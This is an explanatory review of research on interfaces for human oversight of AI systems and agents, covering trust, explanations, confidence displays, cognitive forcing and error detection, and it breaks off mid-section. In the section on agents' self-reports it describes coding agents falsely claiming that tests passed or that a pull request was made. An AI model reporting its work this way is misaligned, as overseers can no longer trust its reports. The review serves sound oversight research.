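# User interfaces for overseeing AI systems: who should design them, when, and what the evidence shows

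## What an oversight interface is and what the overseer has to do

An oversight interface is the set of displays, prompts and controls a person uses to monitor, approve, correct or stop an AI system. That person, the overseer, may be someone using an assistant at home, a professional who receives a system's recommendations, or an operator who watches a system as it runs. The overseer has to notice the system's errors and correct them. This is more pressing with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database, and so can spend money or delete a file before anyone has read what they did.

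Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) explain the problem with a simple hypothetical case in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. A user asks an agent to buy tickets to local museums. The agent opens a browser, picks a museum and a date, fills in the form and reaches the payment page with the wrong day selected. The user can take over the browser or refuse the payment, but neither option helps unless something on the screen lets them notice the date. The error is harder to catch if the date matches the request but the museum is closed that day. Comparing the booking with the request would not reveal it, because the user also needs the opening hours, which the agent may never have put on the screen.

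### The steps of oversight

The overseer of such a task has to state the goal, see what the system is doing, judge it, allow or refuse it, and correct or stop it. Magentic-UI, the research interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, has a part for each of these duties.

The user states the goal in a text box, and the agent replies with a plan that the user can edit before any of it runs. At this point, the user can correct the agent in a few words, for example by telling it to prefer the museum's own website to a reseller.

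The user can follow the agent's work through a live view of its browser and an action trace, which is the agent's displayed record of its plans, steps, explanations and screenshots. The system generates the text in the trace, and that text can be wrong. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one in the screenshot, which someone reading only the text would have missed.

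The overseer judges the agent's work mostly at the final answer, where Magentic-UI gives a summary of the process along with the result. Icons in the trace link individual actions to their screenshots, so a suspicious user can look further. The overseer also decides whether to permit certain actions. An approval prompt is a request for a person's permission before the agent acts, and Magentic-UI shows one before actions that the agent cannot reverse, such as a payment.

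To correct the agent, the user can write to it in a chat box or take over the browser. Some designs let the user fix an error closer to where they find it. *HANSEL* (2026) describes one such interface. If the agent searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can change the location on a live copy of the page, and the agent's other filters stay in place.

The steps depend on one another. A takeover button does not help a user who has not seen the problem. The steps also depend on timing. A user who leaves the agent running and comes back an hour later sees and judges everything at once, when it is too late to refuse an action unless a prompt made the agent wait.

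### Interface design and AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system produce the outcomes people intend, without undesirable side effects. Developers pursue it largely by training the model. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the work belongs in the interface, because the user of an AI system describes an outcome and leaves the operations to the system. In older software, the user picks each operation, such as deleting a word or opening a page. The design theorist Donald Norman described two gulfs that any user must cross: working out what input will achieve the goal, and understanding what state the system is now in. The paper adapts these gulfs to AI and arrives at three objectives.

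Specification alignment is agreement on what the system should do. Process alignment is agreement on how it should do it, which includes giving the user some control over the process and some view of it. Evaluation alignment means helping the user verify and understand the result. The running example is the request "Write a TODO app", which leaves open the programming language, the platform and the features. An assistant supports specification alignment if it first replies with a description, such as an app in JavaScript and HTML in which users can add and delete items. It supports process alignment by naming the code libraries it will use, and evaluation alignment by running the finished app in a sandbox, a closed environment where the user can safely try it.

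In the museum case, restating the order with its date could let the user catch the wrong day before paying. Choosing between the official site and a reseller is a matter of process. Showing opening hours next to the date on the last screen would help with evaluation. Even a model that follows instructions perfectly would still need to restate the order, because the instruction has gaps that somebody has to fill. Interface design bears on alignment here, since developers can narrow the gaps by training the model to follow instructions better or by having the system ask the user a question.

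How much the user and the system should agree on before the system acts depends on how serious a mistake would be. Terry and colleagues want the user to be able to check the system's interpretation beforehand when an action is costly, affects safety or cannot be undone. They do not want full agreement before every action, since a programmer, for example, can ignore a bad code suggestion.

Terry and colleagues propose a framework and illustrate it with existing products. They do not measure whether people catch more errors with such features, and they set aside the problem of AI systems that deceive. They also think it may be impossible in theory to close the evaluation gap completely for sufficiently capable systems. Twelve referees, for example, worked for four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a problem about packing spheres, and concluded that they could not certify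 it.

### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers met a version of this difficulty long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and aircraft cockpits where designers had replaced manual control with computers but kept a person on hand for abnormal conditions. Bainbridge argues that designers who see the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little thought for how to support that work. These tasks are mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

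Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring a written log does not keep operators attentive either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

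Bainbridge called monitoring the plant's computer "an impossible task". The computer is there because it makes decisions faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far the operator's judgement can be relied on.

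Taking over is also hard because manual skill fades without use, as does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. Operators also need time to work out what the process is doing; in manual plants, they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Yet they tend to be asked to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

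Several of her conclusions concern the display. A controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is past control, so automatic systems should fail obviously. A screen that is ideal for normal operation can hide an abnormal state. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. An agent that books the wrong day does not fail obviously, because its confirmation page looks just like the one for a correct booking. This is a silent defect, an error in work that looks finished and passes the visible checks.

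Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to overseeing AI agents. She drew on other people's studies of plants and aircraft, where an operator may have seconds or minutes to act. A person reviewing an agent's finished work can often take longer, and she herself thought that people free of time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". "Impossible task" fairly describes oversight when the output is beyond the overseer's expertise or arrives faster than anyone can read. With the tickets, though, anyone can check a date against a museum's opening hours, so the difficulty is getting the user to look and showing them the right thing.

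### Trust and reliance

Many of the terms for problems in how people use automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly and make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped.

Complacency is a form of misuse in which people monitor a system less closely because it has usually been right. A user whose agent got the last thirty bookings right may not check the thirty-first. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. People who hand a job to an agent so they can do something else are in the same situation.

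Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. For example, the user reads in the agent's summary that the museum is open on Monday and accepts this without opening the museum's own page.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. Overtrust leads to misuse. In one of the paper's examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated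 controllers.

A user's trust in a system can be right on average but too coarse to reflect differences in how well it performs. Lee and See distinguished calibration from resolution, meaning how finely trust separates more capable automation from less capable, and from specificity, meaning whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A user with specific trust might accept the opening hours an agent reports but check its price calculations. Behaviour also depends on workload and available time, so at the end of a long day, a reviewer with a sound opinion of the system can still approve its output without checking it.

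Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. It requires more of the overseer than calibration does. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time and a user believes exactly that. The user's trust is perfectly calibrated, but if they therefore accept every output, they will accept every error. An interface that reports only the system's overall accuracy doesn't help them avoid this, because they can't tell from that figure which outputs to doubt.

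### Counting what a reviewer catches

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's job as signal detection, the problem of telling a signal from noise. They call oversight effective when it reliably reduces the risks of using the system. Measuring this requires both the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs or dangerous actions that the overseer catches, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs or safe actions that the overseer wrongly rejects. The effect of these rates depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong to begin with.

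Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong, a base rate of 2%. A reviewer has a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. (These numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Correct outputs | about 29 | about 951 | 980 |
| All outputs | about 37 | about 963 | 1,000 |

The reviewer approves about 96% of the outputs. A perfect reviewer, who rejected all 20 wrong ones and nothing else, would approve 98%. So the approval rate of a person who misses most of the errors sits two points from the ideal, and on the side that looks stricter. With base rate *b*, hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*, the approval rate is

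1 − (*b* × *H* + (1 − *b*) × *F*).

An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how good the oversight is. If *F* stays at 3% and *H* rises from 0 to 100%, approvals fall only from about 97% to about 95%. Someone who rejected 37 outputs at random would have the same approval rate as the reviewer in the table but would catch, on average, fewer than one of the 20 errors.

The review in the table lowers the share of errors among approved outputs from 2% to about 1.25%, but it rejects 29 good outputs to catch 8 bad ones. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, this is worthwhile if letting an error through does more than about four times as much harm as a needless rejection. That is probably true of a payment to the wrong account and probably not of a clumsy sentence in an email.

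The same arithmetic applies to automatic warnings. A warning light with a 95% hit rate and a 3% false-alarm rate would flag 19 of the 20 errors but also 29 correct outputs, so most of its warnings would be false. Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced them to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate.

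A reviewer might catch only 40% of errors because the screen shows evidence of 80% of them and the reviewer notices half of those, or because the evidence is always there but the reviewer is too busy to catch more. A better display would help in the first case, and a lighter workload might do more in the second. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which outputs were wrong, either from an independent check on a sample of approved work or from planted errors. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

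An organisation's claim that a human reviews every output includes few of these quantities. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, warned that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

Parasuraman and Riley used a harsher word, "abuse", for designers building and managers introducing automation without due regard for human performance, which leaves the operator's role as a by-product. Someone has to design the overseer's role if it is to be more than a by-product. How much can a different display, prompt or control raise the hit rate without giving the overseer too many false alarms? When during development should a system's makers settle these choices, given that some may be hard to change later? Should the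 choices be made by the engineers who build the system, by specialists in human factors (the study of how people perform with machines, and the design of machines to fit them), or by the people who will oversee it?

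## How displays, explanations and confidence signals change trust

In the simplest form of oversight, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to follow it. For example, a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis, or an exam supervisor gets an alert that a candidate may be cheating. The overseer looks at the display, judges how reliable the recommendation is, sometimes checks it, and then accepts or rejects it.

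In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed participants photographs of meals and asked them to find each meal's highest-carbohydrate ingredient and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, suggested replacements, and explained each suggestion with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Participants could have noticed the omission by comparing the AI's list with the photograph.

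When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people working without it found the right one on 49% of questions, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion and its explanation. Many in the second group could presumably have done better by looking at the photograph first. Buçinca and colleagues think people seldom analyse each recommendation and instead act on a general impression of the system's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve.

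People follow language models in much the same way. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026), a talk by a Duolingo engineer, summarises a Wharton study in which people answered reasoning questions with an AI assistant available. Compared with unaided reasoning, their scores rose by about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. Those who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed it about 80% of the time.

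A display that only makes people more trusting leads them to catch fewer wrong answers (a lower hit rate) and reject fewer correct ones (a lower false-alarm rate). To improve oversight, a display has to help people tell wrong answers from correct ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the proposed remedies into designs that tell people more about the system and its reliability, such as explanations and confidence figures, and designs that prompt people to consider the evidence themselves.

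### Explanations

By 2020, many experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI in these experiments was usually far more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. With a gap that large, an explanation can raise their combined accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often.

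Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In their studies, 1,626 crowd workers, about 100 per condition, either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an LSAT answer.

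On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern did not hold for the book reviews, possibly because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes.

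Language models explain their answers fluently by default. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no style questions each, with answers attributed to a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and varied whether each answer was right, had an explanation and had clickable sources. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Adding sources instead of an explanation raised agreement with correct answers to 73% but lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%.

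*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. The study recruited secondary-school graduates, 25 for each condition, and used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong. Some participants saw only the answers. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer.

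Converted into hit rates and false-alarm rates, the results of the two experiments look like this:

| Task and display | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: answer only | 22% | 33% |
| Factual questions: explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Factual questions: sources | 32% | 27% |
| Factual questions: explanation and sources | 23% | 20% |
| Exam problems: answer only | 46% | 40% |
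| Exam problems: argument for the answer | 42% | 26% |
| Exam problems: reasoning trace | 46% | 25% |
| Exam problems: summary of the trace | 49% | 34% |
| Exam problems: arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |

People who saw only Theta's answer rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible. That choice partly explains the low hit rates, which would probably be higher on ordinary questions.

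In both experiments, people who saw a one-sided explanation accepted more answers, so they rejected fewer wrong ones and fewer correct ones. In Palod and colleagues' data, people who saw a reasoning trace caught as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, and rejected far fewer correct ones. This result is more favourable to traces than their conclusion that traces, too, are persuasive without being informative. People who saw arguments for and against the answer caught the largest share of wrong answers, seven percentage points more than people who saw only the answer. But each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so this lead amounts to about seven judgements and could easily be chance.

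Some other evidence supports showing both sides. In an exploratory analysis, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people who saw a language model's arguments for each of two possible answers were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong. But the study found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

#### When explanations do help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people decide when to rely on an AI's answers to LSAT questions. With the AI's answer alone, people agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong ones. When a language model also explained the answer, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Explanations by experts helped less.

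The share of questions that a person gets right with an AI's help is

*a* × *A* + (1 − *a*) × *R*,

where *a* is the share of the AI's answers that are correct, *A* is the share of those that the person accepts, and *R* is the share of wrong answers from which the person recovers. The study's overall accuracies fit this formula if the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answer were right 48.5% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. With the language model's explanations they reached 72.5%, well above the AI alone.

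The LSAT result differs from the result on Theta's trivia questions, probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, so a reader who follows the explanation may find the step that fails. An explanation of a factual answer offers more facts, which a reader who doesn't know the answer usually can't check either. The LSAT result also differs from that of Bansal and colleagues, who used expert explanations and wrote a convincing argument for each wrong option in the same style as the correct one. A model's argument for a wrong answer may have more visible flaws.

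The formula also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. Suppose a system like Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment. Adding explanations to sources would raise the share of questions people answer correctly from about 69% to 74%, but lower the share of the system's wrong answers they catch from 32% to 23%. A company that counts only correct answers would add the explanations. If a wrong answer could lead to a harmful medical decision, the company might do better to leave them out.

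#### Fluency, length and sources

An explanation can influence readers through its wording and through the length it adds to an answer. Psychological research cited by Kim and colleagues found that people favour longer, more detailed explanations and may find an explanation compelling even when it has little content. Readers who lack the time or knowledge to judge the content may judge it by how fluently it is written. Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy, because a language model can write fluently even when its answer is wrong.

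Developers may also have strengthened this effect by training models on which answers people prefer, a common practice that tends to reward longer answers. One participant complained that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". But Kim and colleagues did not vary length or fluency separately from the presence of an explanation, so their experiment can't show how much of the added trust came from the length and how much from the reasons given.

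Contradictions in an explanation counteracted the effect when people noticed them. One of Theta's responses put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions, and people agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers found these contradictions in the models' output rather than planting them, so the questions with contradictory explanations may have differed from the others in other ways too.

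Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the sources may account for only part of this difference. People were slightly less likely to open a source when there was an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues suggest putting the sources above the explanation.

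### Numerical and verbal confidence

A confidence figure could help an overseer decide which answers to check, but only if it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this discrimination and distinguishes it from calibration. A system is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing each success with each failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence.

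Suppose a system gives 400 answers, of which 80 are wrong, and attaches "80% confident" to every one. The figure is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing what to check. A reviewer with time for 100 answers would have to pick at random and would find about 20 errors. Another system, equally accurate, states 95% confidence on 300 answers and 35% on the other 100. If those figures are well calibrated, the first group contains 15 errors and the second 65. A reviewer who checks the 100 doubtful answers can now find 65 of the 80 errors with the same amount of work. (These numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

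Experiments on confidence figures have given modest results. In the beer-review study, people who saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. But nobody saw the recommendation without the confidence, so it is unknown how much the figure itself helped. The model's original confidence scores were also poorly calibrated, and the researchers had to correct them before showing them. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, one version displayed "The AI is X% confident in its suggestion" when the AI was unsure. This made no significant difference compared with showing the explanation alone.

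The LSAT experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* included a display of the AI's predicted probabilities. When people saw these probabilities, they recovered from 35% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% when they saw the answer alone. They also agreed with fewer of its correct answers, 55% instead of 62.5%, and their accuracy hardly changed, at 47% instead of 48.5%. The probabilities seem to have made people more sceptical of the AI in general without helping them see where it was wrong.

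Even when a confidence score identifies the doubtful answers, the overseer must still work out which are wrong. Bansal and colleagues tested an adaptive display that gave reasons only for the AI's answer when the AI was confident, and added reasons for the alternative when it was not. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to solve the question themselves after doubting the AI, and the display did little to expose errors the AI made with high confidence.

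Confidence can also appear in words, as when a chatbot writes "I'm not sure, but". Such wording is only as accurate as the model's estimate of its own certainty, and Palod and colleagues cite research showing that models often overstate their confidence when asked for it, particularly on specialised subjects. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises several experiments showing that simple disclaimers that stay on the screen can reduce over-reliance. Marking the individual words a model is uncertain about also reduces over-reliance, but it often slows users down and does not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

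### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An AI's recommendation can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. An interface can avoid this by having people enter their own decision first. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding unaided.

Their own experiment included this order in an "update" version, where participants chose an ingredient from the photograph, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their choice. The researchers expected a disagreement to make people curious about the AI's reasons. The update version was one of three designs that, as a group, reduced over-reliance, but it did not differ significantly from the other two. Each participant tried two of nine designs, so fewer than 50 people on average saw each one, too few to show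 whether deciding first works better than, say, having to wait for the recommendation.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice lets the interface record both their initial and final answers. An organisation can then count how often the advice led people to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a correct answer. If only the final decision is recorded, agreement with the AI could mean that the person reached the same conclusion independently or accepted the advice.

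The drawback of asking for an independent judgement is that the person has to do the whole task. That is reasonable for a radiologist who can read a scan in a few minutes, or for a teacher marking a short essay. It makes little sense when the AI has summarised thousands of pages so that nobody else has to read them, though an interface could still ask for an independent judgement on a sample.

### Cognitive forcing

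Cognitive forcing means designing an interaction so that people have to think before accepting an answer. The idea comes partly from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses during diagnosis serve this purpose. Besides the "update" version, Buçinca and colleagues tested one that made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion and one that showed it only if they clicked a button. Using data from 199 crowd workers, they compared these three designs with two that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately.

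When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs followed its choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the immediate designs. The difference is 0.36 standard deviations, small to moderate by the usual conventions. People using the forcing designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the immediate designs and 49% for people who had no AI. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, the forcing and immediate groups did about equally well, at 57% and 56%.

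The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy demanding mental work, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait correctly chose both the ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. Among people low in the trait, the increase from 3% to 6% was not significant. Forcing helped both groups about equally with the easier job of finding the ingredient.

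#### The Duolingo experiment

Duolingo tested trained reviewers in their normal work. The Duolingo English Test is an online language exam whose results universities use in admissions. Human supervisors review recordings of the exam along with automatic alerts of possible cheating. One detector looks for copy-typing, where a candidate's typing suggests they are copying a text instead of writing one.

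According to Lee, the team took past sessions with no cheating, attached fabricated copy-typing alerts to particular moments, and gave the sessions to the supervisors as ordinary work. The verdicts had no effect on the candidates. The supervisors, who normally scored above 90% on accuracy checks, upheld half of the fabricated alerts.

The team then changed the written guidelines and left the detector and the screen as they were. The new guidelines described alerts as preliminary, gave supervisors the final decision, and required supervisors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding an alert. The estimated rejection rate rose from 50% to 71% for fabricated alerts and from 9% to 13% for genuine ones. The studies were run one after the other, without random assignment to the old or new guidelines, so something else may have changed in between.

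The new guidelines reduce the total number of wrong verdicts only if more than about 16% of alerts are false. Out of 100 false alerts and 100 genuine ones, supervisors would make 59 mistakes under the old guidelines and 42 under the new. If less than about 16% of alerts were false, supervisors would dismiss more additional genuine cases than they would avoid false accusations. An exam that affects admissions and visas might still prefer the new guidelines, since a false accusation can seriously harm a candidate.

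Lee puts the detector's false-positive rate at about 1%. As with the earlier warning light example, many of its alerts could still be false if cheating is rare. About half would be false if one session in 100 involved copy-typing and the detector caught every case.

Lee gives another example of an on-screen question that hinders good judgement. The original interface reported that a candidate was wearing headphones and asked whether to flag the session. A supervisor who saw a hearing aid would answer no, even though the detector had correctly found a headphone-like object. If Duolingo used that answer to improve the detector, it would wrongly record the detection as a mistake. Asking separately whether the detection was right and whether there was a violation avoids the confusion.

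### Whether people and AI do better together

Results from single experiments can vary widely with the task and the AI's accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

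Their best-known result is that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever was better in the same experiment, the people alone or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). But they did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, from 0.53 to 0.74). So the AI usually helped people, but when it was better than they were, it would often have scored higher working alone.

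People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). In one study of bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In the same researchers' test with fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

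The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose among set options (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the combination did better on average than either alone (*g* = 0.19). That gain was based on 34 results and was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Showing the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference on average.

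Most of those experiments predate assistants built on language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. From 420 papers, it again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Across the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The researchers themselves checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, so errors by the agents may remain. Still, the results closely resemble the earlier ones, although the two analyses share almost no studies.

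This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone. They may have helped people judge the AI's answers, or they may have persuaded people to follow an AI that was better at the task. Combinations in which people and the AI handled different parts of the job also did better, including when compared with the better of the two alone. These are correlations across studies that differ in many other ways.

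Both analyses are evidence against assuming that decisions will be more accurate if a person makes the final one. They don't show that human review is pointless when an AI is more accurate than the reviewer, because the experiments mostly measure average performance, in which a needless rejection can count as much as a missed error. An overseer may be there to stop a rare but very harmful mistake.

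### Why users may dislike the designs that work

Cognitive forcing takes extra time or effort every time people use it but helps only when the AI is wrong. For example, a system that is right 98% of the time might impose a 30-second wait before each recommendation. If the wait prevented people from following 16% of the wrong recommendations, the size of the effect in the meal experiment, they would wait about two and a half hours for each bad decision avoided, and they might never learn that they had avoided it.

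The dislike in that experiment was weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others, 2.95 against 2.64. They also trusted the AI slightly less with these designs and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but neither difference was significant. There was clearer evidence that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse on the questions where the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues compare this with research on teaching, in which students preferred easy, passive lessons and thought they had learned more from them, although they learned more from demanding ones.

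User ratings can therefore mislead designers. When Kim and colleagues added explanations to Theta's wrong answers, people rated the justification 5.5 out of 7 instead of 2.8 but caught fewer of the errors. In the exam-problem experiment, participants found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more than any other kind of explanation, although it had the lowest hit rate. A company that chose among these displays by user satisfaction would probably pick the ones that led people to accept the most wrong answers.

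But an effective interface can also be pleasant to use. The LSAT participants rated the language model's explanations highest, and those explanations also helped them most. A developer can't distinguish that case from Theta's by satisfaction ratings alone, but can do so by including some answers known to be wrong in a user test and measuring the hit rate and false-alarm rate alongside the ratings.

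The same problem affects products that learn from how people use them. Lee warns that if a system records only that a user accepted an answer, it will count that answer as a success even if the user deletes it a minute later. She recommends recording what the user kept and changed. She also recommends slowing users down more when the stakes are higher, so that an interface would slow someone reviewing an exam verdict but not someone having a casual conversation.

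## Finding errors in an AI agent's work

Checking an agent's work is harder than checking one recommendation. In the meal experiment, people could find the AI's mistake by comparing a list of ingredients with a photograph. An agent may search several websites, filter the results and do a calculation before it answers, and a mistake at any point can spoil the result. If a hypothetical agent gets each of 12 steps right 98% of the time and every step matters, it gets the whole task right only 78% of the time. When it fails, the user usually has to find the one wrong step among the 12.

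*HANSEL* analysed 96 records of AI agents working on websites. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but only about three contained anything a user would need to verify the answer. The others were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

Agents also make assumptions about details that the user never thought to specify. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked Magentic-UI to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to two Seattle attractions. The agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State when it priced the Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, but that they lived elsewhere when it priced the Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. The assumption seems to have depended on each website's layout, and a user who saw only the final figure would not know that the agent had made it.

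The reviewer also lacks the knowledge that comes from doing the work. Someone who had looked up the ticket prices would know if one was missing. Reading the whole record could make up for this, but it takes so long that people tend to read only parts of it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 software developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. The developers, 12 of whom worked at the same technology company, gave their agents fairly small tasks, so a full review would have been easier for them than for people whose agents run for hours.

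### The agent's report on itself

A reviewer who does not read the record of an agent's actions usually starts with its closing summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with automatic logs from 5,115 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims. On average, the summary referred to about 9% of the actions.

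The low figure is not a fault in itself, since a summary that listed every action would be useless. False claims about results are more of a problem. One agent reported "All tests pass" in a session whose log contained no test run, only searches through the test files. Another reported creating a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code, when it had only inspected files and an earlier run. The researchers found these cases by checking 99 claims by hand. They chose the claims to cover different kinds of verdict, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how common false reports are.

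When an agent had followed its original plan, its summary matched its actions well. The further it had departed from the plan, the more the order of events in the summary resembled the plan instead of the log. A user who approved the plan and later reads the summary may therefore find that they agree, even though the agent did something else.

Most such problems may be minor. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, in which most misunderstandings between developers and agents wasted effort and reduced trust but did no damage. Both studies examined logs and did not test how many errors people notice.

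### The aquarium pass

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three small studies of Magentic-UI. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company used it to run three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting a website's tuna appetisers in a file, and finding how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if two adults and two children, aged five and two, visited four times a year. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and try again.

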